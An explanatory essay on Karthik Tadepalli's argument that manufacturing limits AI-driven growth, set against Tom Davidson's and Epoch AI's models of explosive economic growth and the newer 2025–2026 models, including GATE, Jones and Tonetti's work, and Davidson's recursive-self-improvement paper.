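# Karthik Tadepalli on Tom Davidson's and Epoch's models of explosive growth from AI

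## What Davidson and Epoch argued, 2021–2023

Karthik Tadepalli is a development economist and a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance. According to GovAI's page *Karthik Tadepalli*, he studies the economic effects of advanced AI, including its effects on growth in developing countries. He has also written many posts on the Effective Altruism Forum about how poor countries grow. In *Growth theory for EAs*, Tadepalli (2024) explained that growth economics can inform both policy for poor countries and forecasts of what AI will do to society.

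Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could raise that rate to 30% or more before 2100, so that the economy would double every two or three years. He called this explosive growth. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much priority to give to risks from AI. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause such growth.

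### How ideas once made growth speed up

Davidson starts with the long-run record of economic growth. In the series he used, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold acceleration took about five hundred years, compared with more than six thousand for the first. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model to this history that gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson did not take that date at face value, because growth has stopped accelerating. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since around 1900.

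He wanted to explain both why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up, and he found an explanation in idea-based growth models. In these models, long-run growth comes from new ideas, which everyone can reuse without using them up. Davidson (2021) gives an example in a plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. In the example, every hundred new ideas let the population double, perhaps through better farming or less disease. A small population needs 3,000 years to find its first hundred ideas. The larger population then finds the next hundred in 1,000 years, and the hundred after that take only 300. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose (the demographic transition). New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, so they no longer sped up the search for further ideas, and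 growth levelled off.

The ancient history is a weak point. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, across five regions long isolated from one another, the ranking by early population exactly matched the ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions are few, and Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson grants that estimates of output before 1500 are very uncertain. Growth may have been flat for thousands of years and then risen once, around the industrial revolution. He also argues, without using the ancient data, that standard models of growth since 1900 often produce explosive growth too, once he assumes that machines can replace workers.

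That assumption matters because it makes labour accumulable again, meaning that people can raise the stock of it by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable. Human labour was too as long as more food meant more people, but in rich countries it no longer is. An AI system that does a worker's job is a kind of machine, so its owner can spend what it earns on more AI systems. The old loop then restarts with AI systems in place of people.

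### Why growth is steady, and what would speed it up

Growth models make this precise with an idea production function, an equation for how much technology improves in a year. A simple version is:

ΔA = c × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is higher if old ideas help researchers, as the internet does now, and lower if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of technology, c × L ÷ A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces an ever smaller percentage gain.

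Davidson takes a cautious value from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who in 2020 estimated φ at −2.1 for the United States. The bottom of the fraction is then A^3.1, so each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate. Growth can still be steady if the number of researchers keeps rising. If it rises by 3.1% a year, technology improves by 1% a year. In a passage that Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper* quotes, the economist Chad Jones traced growth in income per person to growth in the number of researchers, and that to population growth.

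Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth is the ultimate reason for the steady growth of the past century. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so by the same equation, income growth should slow too without AI. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only every 50 years or so.

If output can buy AI researchers, births no longer limit L. Better technology raises output, some of that output pays for more AI researchers, and they improve the technology further. The number of researchers grows faster and faster, which can more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

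Here is an example, with invented numbers, of the part of the loop in which machines build more machines. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that output is A times the stock of capital. People invest 25% of output in new machines, and 5% of existing machines wear out each year. Capital then grows at a rate of 0.25 × A − 0.05. With A at 1/3, a dollar's worth of machines yields 33 cents of output a year, and capital grows by 3.3%. (The American economy's ratio of output to capital was just under 0.3 in 2019, on the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use.) With A at 1.4, capital grows by 30%. Getting from 1/3 to 1.4 takes about 144 years if A improves by 1% a year, and about 29 years if it improves by 5%. In this example, then, fully automating production is not enough by itself to bring explosive growth within a lifetime. The timing depends heavily on how fast research goes, and so on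 whether AI speeds up research as well.

Davidson also worked through a less favourable case, in which a fixed supply of land and natural resources holds production back. Growth then accelerates if α ÷ (1 − α) is greater than 1 − φ, where α is the weight of accumulable inputs in producing both goods and ideas. On Bloom's estimate, 1 − φ is about 3. Today only capital counts towards α, so α is roughly 0.4 and the ratio is 0.67. If AI lets capital take over the role of labour, α might be 0.9, and the ratio would be 9. The threshold is α = 0.75, so land and resources would need a weight of more than a quarter to prevent acceleration in this model.

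### Substitutes and bottlenecks

How well machines can replace people is therefore central. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, suppose a standard production function gives capital and labour equal weight, and the economy starts with equal amounts of both. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the workforce is fixed, even unlimited machines can only double output. If the elasticity is 2, there is no ceiling. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion good laptops make many workers more productive, but after ten billion, another billion hardly matters because nobody is free to use them. An AI system that can do the laptop user's work removes that limit.

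Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. In many of the models Davidson examined, explosive growth requires AI to raise this elasticity above 1.

The best-known objection to explosive growth starts from differences between tasks, which a single elasticity for the whole economy doesn't capture. Farming once made up a large share of output. Machines made it far more productive, food became cheap, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further gains on farms now add little to total growth. This is the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take a rising share of spending and hold back total growth. Philippe Aghion and colleagues built a model in which every task is essential. In their model, if AI automates every task but one, growth eventually falls to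 the rate at which people can improve that task.

Davidson accepted the logic but disputed how much it rules out. People might eventually automate every essential task, or reorganise work to avoid those that are hard to automate. There could also be a long boom before a bottleneck slows growth. If human carers are the last bottleneck, for example, care starts as a small share of spending, and the rest of the economy can grow explosively until that share becomes large. He was less sure about physical delays, such as mining and moving raw materials or running slow experiments. He wrote that an unforeseen bottleneck of this kind was among the strongest objections, though he put the chance that one would prevent 30% growth at below half.

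### Davidson's odds in 2021

In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance above 30% that AI able to replace human workers arrives early enough by a chance above one third that growth then reaches 30%. His central estimate was about 25% in the summary and about 30% in the full report, and he described it as unstable. In a reply under his forum post of the summary, he added that his detailed probabilities assume that civilisation does not collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu report the 30% central estimate as a probability given advanced AI, but in Davidson's text it already includes the chance that such AI never comes.

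Davidson's odds of explosive growth were far higher than those of most economists. In a 2018 survey, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. Davidson noted that the survey did not mention AI or the longer history of growth. He conceded more to William Nordhaus, who ran seven tests on American data for early signs of explosive growth. Five were negative, and the other two suggested it would come around 2100. In response, Davidson lowered his odds for the years before 2040 but hardly changed them for the second half of the century.

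The AI Davidson had in mind has to replace people in most jobs, such as doing scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. He thought AI that could automate only research would probably still lead to explosive growth, because working out how to automate the remaining tasks is itself research. That step is open to doubt if the remaining tasks are slow physical ones, and Tadepalli's 2024 argument about manufacturing is relevant to it.

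### Epoch's review

Erdil and Besiroglu identified three drivers of explosive growth. The main one is Davidson's feedback between ideas and output, and they derived the threshold above which it makes growth accelerate. With Bloom's figures for research, the threshold is met if doubling all machines and AI workers, at a fixed level of technology, raises output by more than about 60%. Economists usually expect such a doubling to nearly double output, which is well above the threshold.

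Even without new ideas, investment alone can make the labour force grow explosively if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output reaches 30% growth. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation as they estimated, which they considered possible, explosive growth is unlikely at those prices, although they expected hardware to become much cheaper. Their figure also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000 at the time.

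The remaining driver is a one-off jump in output as AI takes over many tasks within a short period. Suppose that humans keep 10% of tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI supplies practically unlimited work on the other tasks, and people move to the remaining 10%, output rises 100-fold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this took 17 years, but about 6% if it took 80. Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this argument least. The assumption of practically unlimited AI work is generous, since they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

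They then rated nine counterarguments. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the review, lists three as the strongest: regulation, slow automation, and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cited England, which tried to stop its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the rewards for evading limits on AI to be even greater, though they conceded that visible accidents could frighten governments into action.

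If automation were slow, the same gains would be spread over many decades. Epoch's researchers thought general-purpose robotics was the most plausible cause of such a delay. But they cited forecasts, including Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, in which full automation follows the first large economic effects within a few decades at most. They added that automating the last tasks would increase growth the most, because each of those tasks had been holding back all the others. If AI were unreliable, humans would still have to supervise it. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were as low as one third, output would rise only about eightfold, and explosive growth might well not occur. They considered both numbers pessimistic.

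Land, energy and capital worried them somewhat less. They calculated that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy and build on about a hundred times as much land. On capital, they pointed to China, whose economy grew around 10% a year for a long time and as much as 15% in single years. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as that peak, but AI could help build the machines. The comparison is weakened by the fact that China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

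In the July 2024 version of the review, Erdil and Besiroglu rated five of the nine objections "unlikely" (10% to 33%) to block explosive growth and the other four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%). If the objections were independent, the chance that none succeeds would be between 9% and 57%. They argued that the chance is higher than multiplying the ranges would give, because several objections need the same low elasticity of substitution and very capable AI would help people get around many obstacles at once. They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI comes to automate nearly all work. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that widespread automation and explosive growth together have about even odds. They refer readers to other work on the arrival of such AI.

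## Tadepalli's 2024 argument that manufacturing limits AI-driven growth

Tadepalli posted his reading list on 12 September 2024, after a friend asked him for a guide to growth theory for effective altruists (EAs), people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Of the nine papers on the list, two cover the basics, three are those he found most useful for thinking about AI, and four deal with poor countries. One of the basic papers surveys idea-based growth models, the kind Davidson used to build his case. Tadepalli included it because the model is standard and shows how growth models work, but he called it "overrated by EAs" and doubted that it suits questions about AI or global development.

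Tadepalli objected that an idea does little for the economy until someone builds it into a product. "We don't fly on the idea of an airplane," he wrote. In an idea-based model, AI's effect on growth depends only on how well AI can produce new ideas. In a capital-embodied growth model, new technology raises output only once it is built into machines and other capital goods, so manufacturing productivity also limits growth. Even if AI invented a thousand new technologies, growth would still be slow if factories could not make them productively. He concluded that advanced robotics could do more for growth than AI systems that only generate ideas.

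The post drew four comments, one of them an automatic summary, and no reader discussed this argument. One reader asked whether Tadepalli had considered research on economic complexity, which studies how countries move from simple products, such as copper, to complex ones, such as electronics. He said he had not, because he wanted to introduce people to growth theory rather than empirical work. An economist complained that production functions, the equations that turn inputs into output, hide how industries depend on one another, and called them "a form of surrender". That complaint applies as much to the models Tadepalli prefers as to Davidson's.

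Tadepalli also wrote that the choice between the two kinds of model has important implications for effective altruists, and promised to back up that claim "another day". His next two posts, in November 2024 and January 2025, were about internships and development policy. No direct exchange on growth models between him and Davidson or Epoch's researchers is known from the period up to the end of 2024.

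### How a manufacturing bottleneck works

Tadepalli made his argument in words, without equations. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that

output = 2 ÷ (1/D + 1/M)

where D is the supply of designs and M is manufacturing capacity. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI multiplies the supply of designs by a thousand and manufacturing capacity stays the same, output rises to just under 2. If manufacturing capacity also rises tenfold, output reaches about 20.

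This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the result depends heavily on that choice. At an elasticity of 2, the thousandfold rise in designs alone would take output to about 266. An elasticity below 1 is more realistic, because designs are surely a poor substitute for factories. When the elasticity, σ (sigma), is below 1 and two inputs have equal weight, an unlimited supply of one can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 at two thirds and 16 at 0.8.

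### The papers on Tadepalli's list

For the idea-based view of AI, Tadepalli recommends a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones. In their model, AI can automate tasks in both goods production and research. As Tadepalli summarises it, automating production fits recent American evidence, but AI changes growth dramatically only when it can automate research.

His summary is fair for gradual automation. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining production tasks each year, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth in the model settles at a steady rate. But Aghion and his colleagues also consider the case where machines do every task in producing goods. Growth then accelerates because machines build more machines, even if people still do all the research and technology improves at an ordinary rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023) surveyed models of this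 kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that AI that increases production typically speeds up growth. These results support Tadepalli's interest in robotics, since they show that automating production can greatly affect growth.

The capital-embodied model on his list comes from a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu. They distinguish automation, which gives machines new tasks, from capital augmentation, which makes machines better at tasks they already do. Economists had long avoided models with capital augmentation because of a theorem by Hirofumi Uzawa, which implies, roughly, that growth as steady as America's requires technology to act as if it multiplied the number of workers. Better machines seem to break that rule, but Jones and Liu showed that automation and capital augmentation can satisfy it by offsetting each other.

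A simple task model with an elasticity of 0.5 shows how this can happen (the numbers are again invented). Machines do half of all tasks and people do the rest, until automation raises the machines' share to 60%. The existing machines are now spread over more tasks, so each of those tasks gets a sixth less machine time. People are concentrated in the remaining 40%, so each of their tasks gets 25% more work. Suppose that machines also become 44% more productive, which is just enough to make up for spreading them more thinly. Output is then the same as if the machines had not changed and every worker had become 56% more productive, which is the kind of progress Uzawa's theorem allows.

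Both kinds of model can produce steady growth, so America's steady growth over the past two centuries cannot show which one is right. Tadepalli instead cited evidence that capital-embodied models help explain why productivity differs between countries and how wage inequality has changed in the United States. Jones and Tonetti (2026) later found that improvements in machines were the main driver of past American productivity growth. But better machines also begin as ideas, so the two kinds of model differ less than their names suggest. The claim about manufacturing is Tadepalli's own extension of Jones and Liu's framework. They focus on how the abilities of machines improve, and he applied the framework to how well factories could turn AI's inventions into machines.

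The other model Tadepalli recommends for AI is Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum's model of competing firms, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004. In their model, a firm grows by inventing a better version of a product and taking the market from the firm that made the old one. If each improvement makes a product 10% better, and each product improves once every five years on average, the economy grows by about 1.9% a year. To reach 30% a year with improvements of the same size, firms would have to replace every product about every four months.

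Tadepalli inferred that AI affects the economy only through firms' new products, so it would have less effect if firms were slow to adopt it, for example because workers resisted. This is a reasonable use of Klette and Kortum's model, but it adds a delay for adoption. In their version, a firm that invents a better product takes over the market at once.

### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Tadepalli wrote that the paper by Aghion and his colleagues had influenced many effective altruists, and that Davidson's takeoff speeds model was heavily based on it. Davidson presented that model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), not in his 2021 report on explosive growth. In the 2023 work, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value and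 counted as cognitive any work that people could in principle do remotely, as well as the thinking involved in physical jobs.

Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy, the model's median prediction was that this increase would take just three years. It is so fast partly because AI takes over more and more of the research on software and chips, which further improves the next AI systems. Epoch's researchers wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

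Like Aghion and his colleagues, Davidson has AI take over tasks in both production and research. But Tadepalli's objection applies less naturally to Davidson's 2023 model, because new ideas across the whole economy don't drive output in it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that AI raises world output by helping to produce goods and services, and that he left out its effect on research outside software and chips. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, where effective compute grows by about 100% a year, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth once it does 60% of cognitive tasks. Davidson expected the real threshold to be higher.

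Physical capital limits output in the full model. If AI supplied unlimited cognitive labour while physical capital and technology stayed fixed, world output would rise only about fourfold, which matches the formula above at an elasticity of two thirds. That is still a large increase, equal to 30% annual growth for a little over five years. Davidson also tracked the time needed to manufacture new chip designs, a delay that better algorithms avoid because they can run on existing computers at once.

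In a comment on the forum post, Benjamin Hilton asked whether the model took account of the Baumol effect. Davidson replied that it did, because a task matters less to production in the model once AI has automated it. He had also chosen numbers that make physical infrastructure a tighter limit on the production of goods and services than on research. He chose them because he thought billions of digital copies of the smartest people, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human, could speed up research a lot but could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much with existing technology.

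So Davidson had already built a version of the physical bottleneck into his model. But every task in the model is either cognitive or done by physical capital, with no separate category for physical labour. The model therefore cannot directly show a scenario close to Tadepalli's concern, in which AI can do office work but robots still cannot do most manual work.

Davidson dealt with slow adoption outside the model. He guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that going from actually being used for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take about ten, assuming that the AI systems did what people intended. He expected the usual delays with new technology, resistance from workers and firms that AI would replace, and caution about letting AI make important decisions. Tadepalli had much the same barriers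 in mind when he discussed Klette and Kortum.

### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, co-wrote two of the three papers that Tadepalli recommends for AI. He had also reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, which he praised as balanced, and raised a related objection. He thought 30% growth was very unlikely. At that rate, productivity would double about every two and a half years, and each doubling would almost certainly require new equipment. The move from horses to airplanes required new airports, supply chains and skills. People who own the old equipment, or whose skills depend on it, also have reason to resist the change.

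Jones argued that automating a task does not always make it easy to produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may make the traffic worse. Faster travel requires a new mode of transport. AI might help invent one, but invention takes experiments as well as thought. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, the result would take a long time.

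Davidson replied that AI could raise incomes a lot without much new infrastructure. It could supply expert medical, legal and business advice, guide workers in real time, and eventually direct robots in factories and on building sites. He added that if everyone alive consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. This last argument does little to answer an objection about manufacturing, because someone has to build the houses, cars and other goods that rich people buy. In response to the same argument, Jones said that many poor countries do not use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that he saw no account of how AI would solve those problems.

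They also disagreed about how much growth AI could bring before bottlenecks limited it. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of two thirds. By the formula above, Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. At 30% growth, a 50% rise would take about a year and a half, and a fourfold rise just over five years. Neither cited evidence in the exchange that could settle which elasticity is right for AI.

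Both accepted that 30% growth is more plausible for a limited period than for a century. Davidson still thought AI could get past bottlenecks by moving into new areas, such as medicines that greatly extend life or robots for construction. Davidson later wrote in a forum comment that Jones gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, and that he continued to disagree.

### If AI can think but not make things

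Tadepalli's objection is strongest if AI automates cognitive work but not manufacturing. In the illustration with designs and factories, output would then level off at twice manufacturing capacity, however many designs AI produces. The objection is weaker against Davidson's 2021 claim, because Davidson assumes AI that can run and upgrade factories. Such AI would increase manufacturing capacity along with the supply of designs.

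AI might also improve manufacturing before robots can do most physical work. In a forum comment about how quickly AI could bring new medicines into use, Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would slow this down but thought AI could find ways around them. He imagined 100 million of the most competent people working remotely on making and distributing COVID vaccines. They could plan the best use of every factory and truck, train new workers and give everyone instructions in real time. This could raise output from existing factories, perhaps by a lot. But there must be some limit to what better instructions can get out of the same machines, and further growth would require more or better ones.

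People can also build more factories, and extending the illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose investment adds 8% a year to manufacturing capacity and wear removes 5%, so capacity grows by 3%. Unlimited designs double the output from each unit of capacity. If people keep investing the same share of output, investment now adds 16% a year, and both capacity and output grow by 11%. With these numbers, the bottleneck prevents explosive growth, but the economy still grows more than three times as fast as before. Even this assumes there are enough workers or robots to run the new factories.

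Erdil and Besiroglu thought bottlenecks in production were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but listed them among the important open questions. Neither their conclusion nor Davidson's in 2021 settles how long the world might spend with AI that can do most thinking but little physical work. Davidson expected automated research to shorten that period. In Tadepalli's view, the robots needed for physical work are capital goods, so the speed of the change would depend partly on how many robots existing factories could build.

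## What changed in 2025 and 2026: newer growth models and Tadepalli's view of AI

Economists and AI researchers have since built growth models that deal with limits like those Tadepalli described, though none is known to be a reply to him. The models differ widely on timing. In one, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks, while in another, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the tasks AI cannot yet do, many of which are physical.

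### Epoch's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. Investors in the model pay for more AI chips, better chips and better algorithms. AI can then do a larger share of the economy's tasks and more work on each. Output rises, and investors put some of it back into AI.

The model has no growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding machines and workers, so new ideas outside AI add nothing to growth. Growth comes from a digital workforce that can expand much faster than a human one. Tadepalli's complaint that idea-based models skip the step from idea to product doesn't apply to this mechanism, but his concern about manufacturing still does.

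In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that the model produced rapid growth more easily than they had expected. With its default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Reaching 30% growth requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

A simplified calculation helps explain why partial automation matters so much. GATE's default setting for how well one task can stand in for another corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. With that setting, if AI supplies unlimited work on 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%, total useful work rises about 2.5-fold. If output rose as much over five years, it would grow by about 20% a year. Output would rise less if the supply of buildings and machines did not keep up. Such a gain also runs out, so growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over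 more tasks.

Potlogea and Ho did not believe the model's default forecasts and called one of them, 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely. They added three features to slow the model down. In the slower version, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it. Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks, which makes the remaining bottlenecks tighter. (In the simplified calculation above, useful work would then rise only about 1.7-fold.) Even with these changes, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Explosive growth still arrives at around the point of full automation.

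None of these changes concerns manufacturing. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that GATE does not explicitly model robotics or the time new technology takes to spread through the economy. In effect, once AI is capable enough in the model, more computing power increases the supply of bricklaying just as it increases the supply of legal advice. GATE shows that the Baumol effect may slow growth less than many economists think, but its assumptions exclude most of the problem that Tadepalli described.

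GATE implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of everything it produced. The largest commitments at the time were closer to the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. This gap may be a sign of what the model leaves out. The implied investment is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would redirect much of that to the owners of AI. Adding smaller rewards for developers and uncertainty among investors to the model lowers the share only to about 15%.

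Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap. They thought investors might be too cautious or might see obstacles missing from the model, and they listed the unknown cost of automating physical tasks among the possible reasons. If that unknown cost explains much of the gap, investors already share some of Tadepalli's doubts.

Other critics considered GATE too cautious. It does not allow AI software to improve itself rapidly without a matching boom in the wider economy, and adding growth in total factor productivity would presumably make its projected growth faster. Potlogea and Ho concluded that people should not be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't, and gave odds below 1% and above 99% as examples of too much confidence. Davidson's 2021 estimate and Epoch's 2023 estimate both fall well between those extremes.

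### How the remaining human tasks slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, began with the history of automation in the United States. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper per unit of output. When a firm first automates a task, the two options cost the same, so it gains nothing from the switch. It gains later because machines keep improving much faster than people do. In the industries that Jones and Tonetti studied, machines improved faster by at least three percentage points a year.

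As in the model by Aghion and his colleagues, the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit growth. In an example with invented numbers, machines do half of all tasks, people do the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Machines improve by 3% a year, people do not improve, and the numbers of machines and people stay the same. Output grows by 1.5% a year at first. After 73 years, each machine is almost nine times as productive, but output has risen by only about 80% and is growing by just 0.3% a year. By then, about 90% of spending goes to the tasks that people do.

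Machines have to take over more tasks for growth to continue. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people improved at their historical rates, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023. Their result supports Tadepalli's interest in models where machines drive growth, but making machines better at their existing tasks accounts for only a small part of that growth.

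For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to work out which tasks firms automated each year. They called this measurement "heroic" and warned that their numbers were preliminary.

They then simulated a future in which new ideas make machines and people more productive, and automation speeds up the search for ideas, which leads to more automation. Growth accelerates slowly for at least 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a faster scenario, AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually quick, and incomes become infinite in the equations around 2060. Growth would have to pass 30% a year before then, so this scenario includes explosive growth in Davidson's sense, but only once machines can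 do the last of the tasks that had held output back.

The model does not distinguish physical tasks from other tasks. For the faster scenario to come true, work such as building houses and caring for patients would have to follow the path of the computer industry, and Tadepalli's argument gives a reason to doubt that. The model also assumes, in AI's favor, that an improvement in machines applies to all the capital used for a task, including old equipment. In Tadepalli's account, factories first have to produce the new machines. The historical rates that Jones and Tonetti used presumably reflect some of that delay, since American firms also had to replace their equipment.

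Their framework also complicates the disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson about elasticities. Both assumed a fixed set of automated tasks in their calculations. But when machines become cheap compared with workers, firms have a reason to automate more tasks, so over time machines can replace workers more easily than the elasticity between tasks suggests. The size of this effect depends on whether machines that can do the remaining tasks exist or someone can invent and build them.

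The forecasts have also varied. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post of 11 March, cites the same research as predicting that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the faster scenario of the 29 March version, incomes become infinite around 2060. The figures may describe different scenarios, but they show how much the date depends on assumptions about the speed of automation. The blog post largely attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance economists give to weak links.

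### Davidson's 2026 model of feedback between research fields

Davidson returned to explosive growth in a 2026 paper with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and his colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

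*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. The first, from Davidson's 2021 report, is between output and research. In the second, progress in one field of research helps researchers in other fields. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

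An example, again with invented numbers, shows why combining them matters. If AI does all software research, and 10% more research effort makes software 8% better, the better software raises the AI researchers' effective effort by 8%. The next round brings a gain of 6.4%, then about 5%, and progress fades. If advances in other fields and larger research budgets add three percentage points to the first gain, the same 10% increase in effort leads to an 11% gain. If the feedback stays as strong, the next round brings about 12%, and progress keeps speeding up, which software research alone could not have sustained.

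Davidson and his co-authors also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI takes over all software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the model reached a singularity, a point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario takes about 34 years to reach a similar point, partly because Davidson and his co-authors assume that no human task holds software research back.

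This result conflicts with Tadepalli's argument more directly than Davidson's 2021 report did, because people still do most of the work outside software research when the process begins. But Davidson and colleagues add the condition that AI must take over further tasks fast enough to keep bottlenecks from preventing the explosion. Tadepalli's objection gives a reason to question whether it would, because progress in software does not by itself produce the robots needed to take over physical tasks. Larger budgets for AI research would go largely to chips, which factories also have to make.

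The feedback could also be weaker within AI research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that people usually judge its strength by comparing past improvements in algorithms with the growth in research inputs that produced them. If algorithms improved faster than inputs grew, the feedback looks strong enough for an explosion. But parallelization constraints complicate this. A thousand researchers working for a day may achieve much less than one researcher working for a thousand days, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. AI that multiplies the number of researchers would then speed up progress less than one would expect from the increase in their number.

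Faster AI research may not make the economy grow equally fast, because AI could become much more capable while factories and construction sites change slowly. In July 2026, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, described a paper they had written with seven other economists about how AI may speed up AI research. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) explains that they study the question to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, which is one input into judging how dangerous those systems are. The distinction between faster AI research and faster economic growth also matters for understanding how Tadepalli's views have changed.

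### Tadepalli's change of mind about AI progress

On 15 April 2026, Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving, published *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthews (2026) recalled attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 where many people wanted to talk about AI. He had feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract the movement from helping the world's poorest people. Eleven years later, he thought it was extremely obvious that he had been wrong.

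One reader replied that people working on AI safety might have been right about AI without doing much to make it safer. Tadepalli answered that their being right about AI's trajectory was enough to change his own mind a great deal. "I thought AI was a nothingburger," he wrote. He had found it absurdly optimistic to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) by 2047. He attributed that date to "bioanchors", Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy. He now thought the AI safety community had been right about progress and had even underestimated its speed.

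Tadepalli's concession is about what AI can do. He called the community's effect on the risks "a different debate" and did not mention economic growth. Matthews also argued for taking radical forecasts seriously, including forecasts of unprecedented growth. Tadepalli said he was inclined to agree with Matthews, but this is a much weaker claim than predicting growth of 30% a year.

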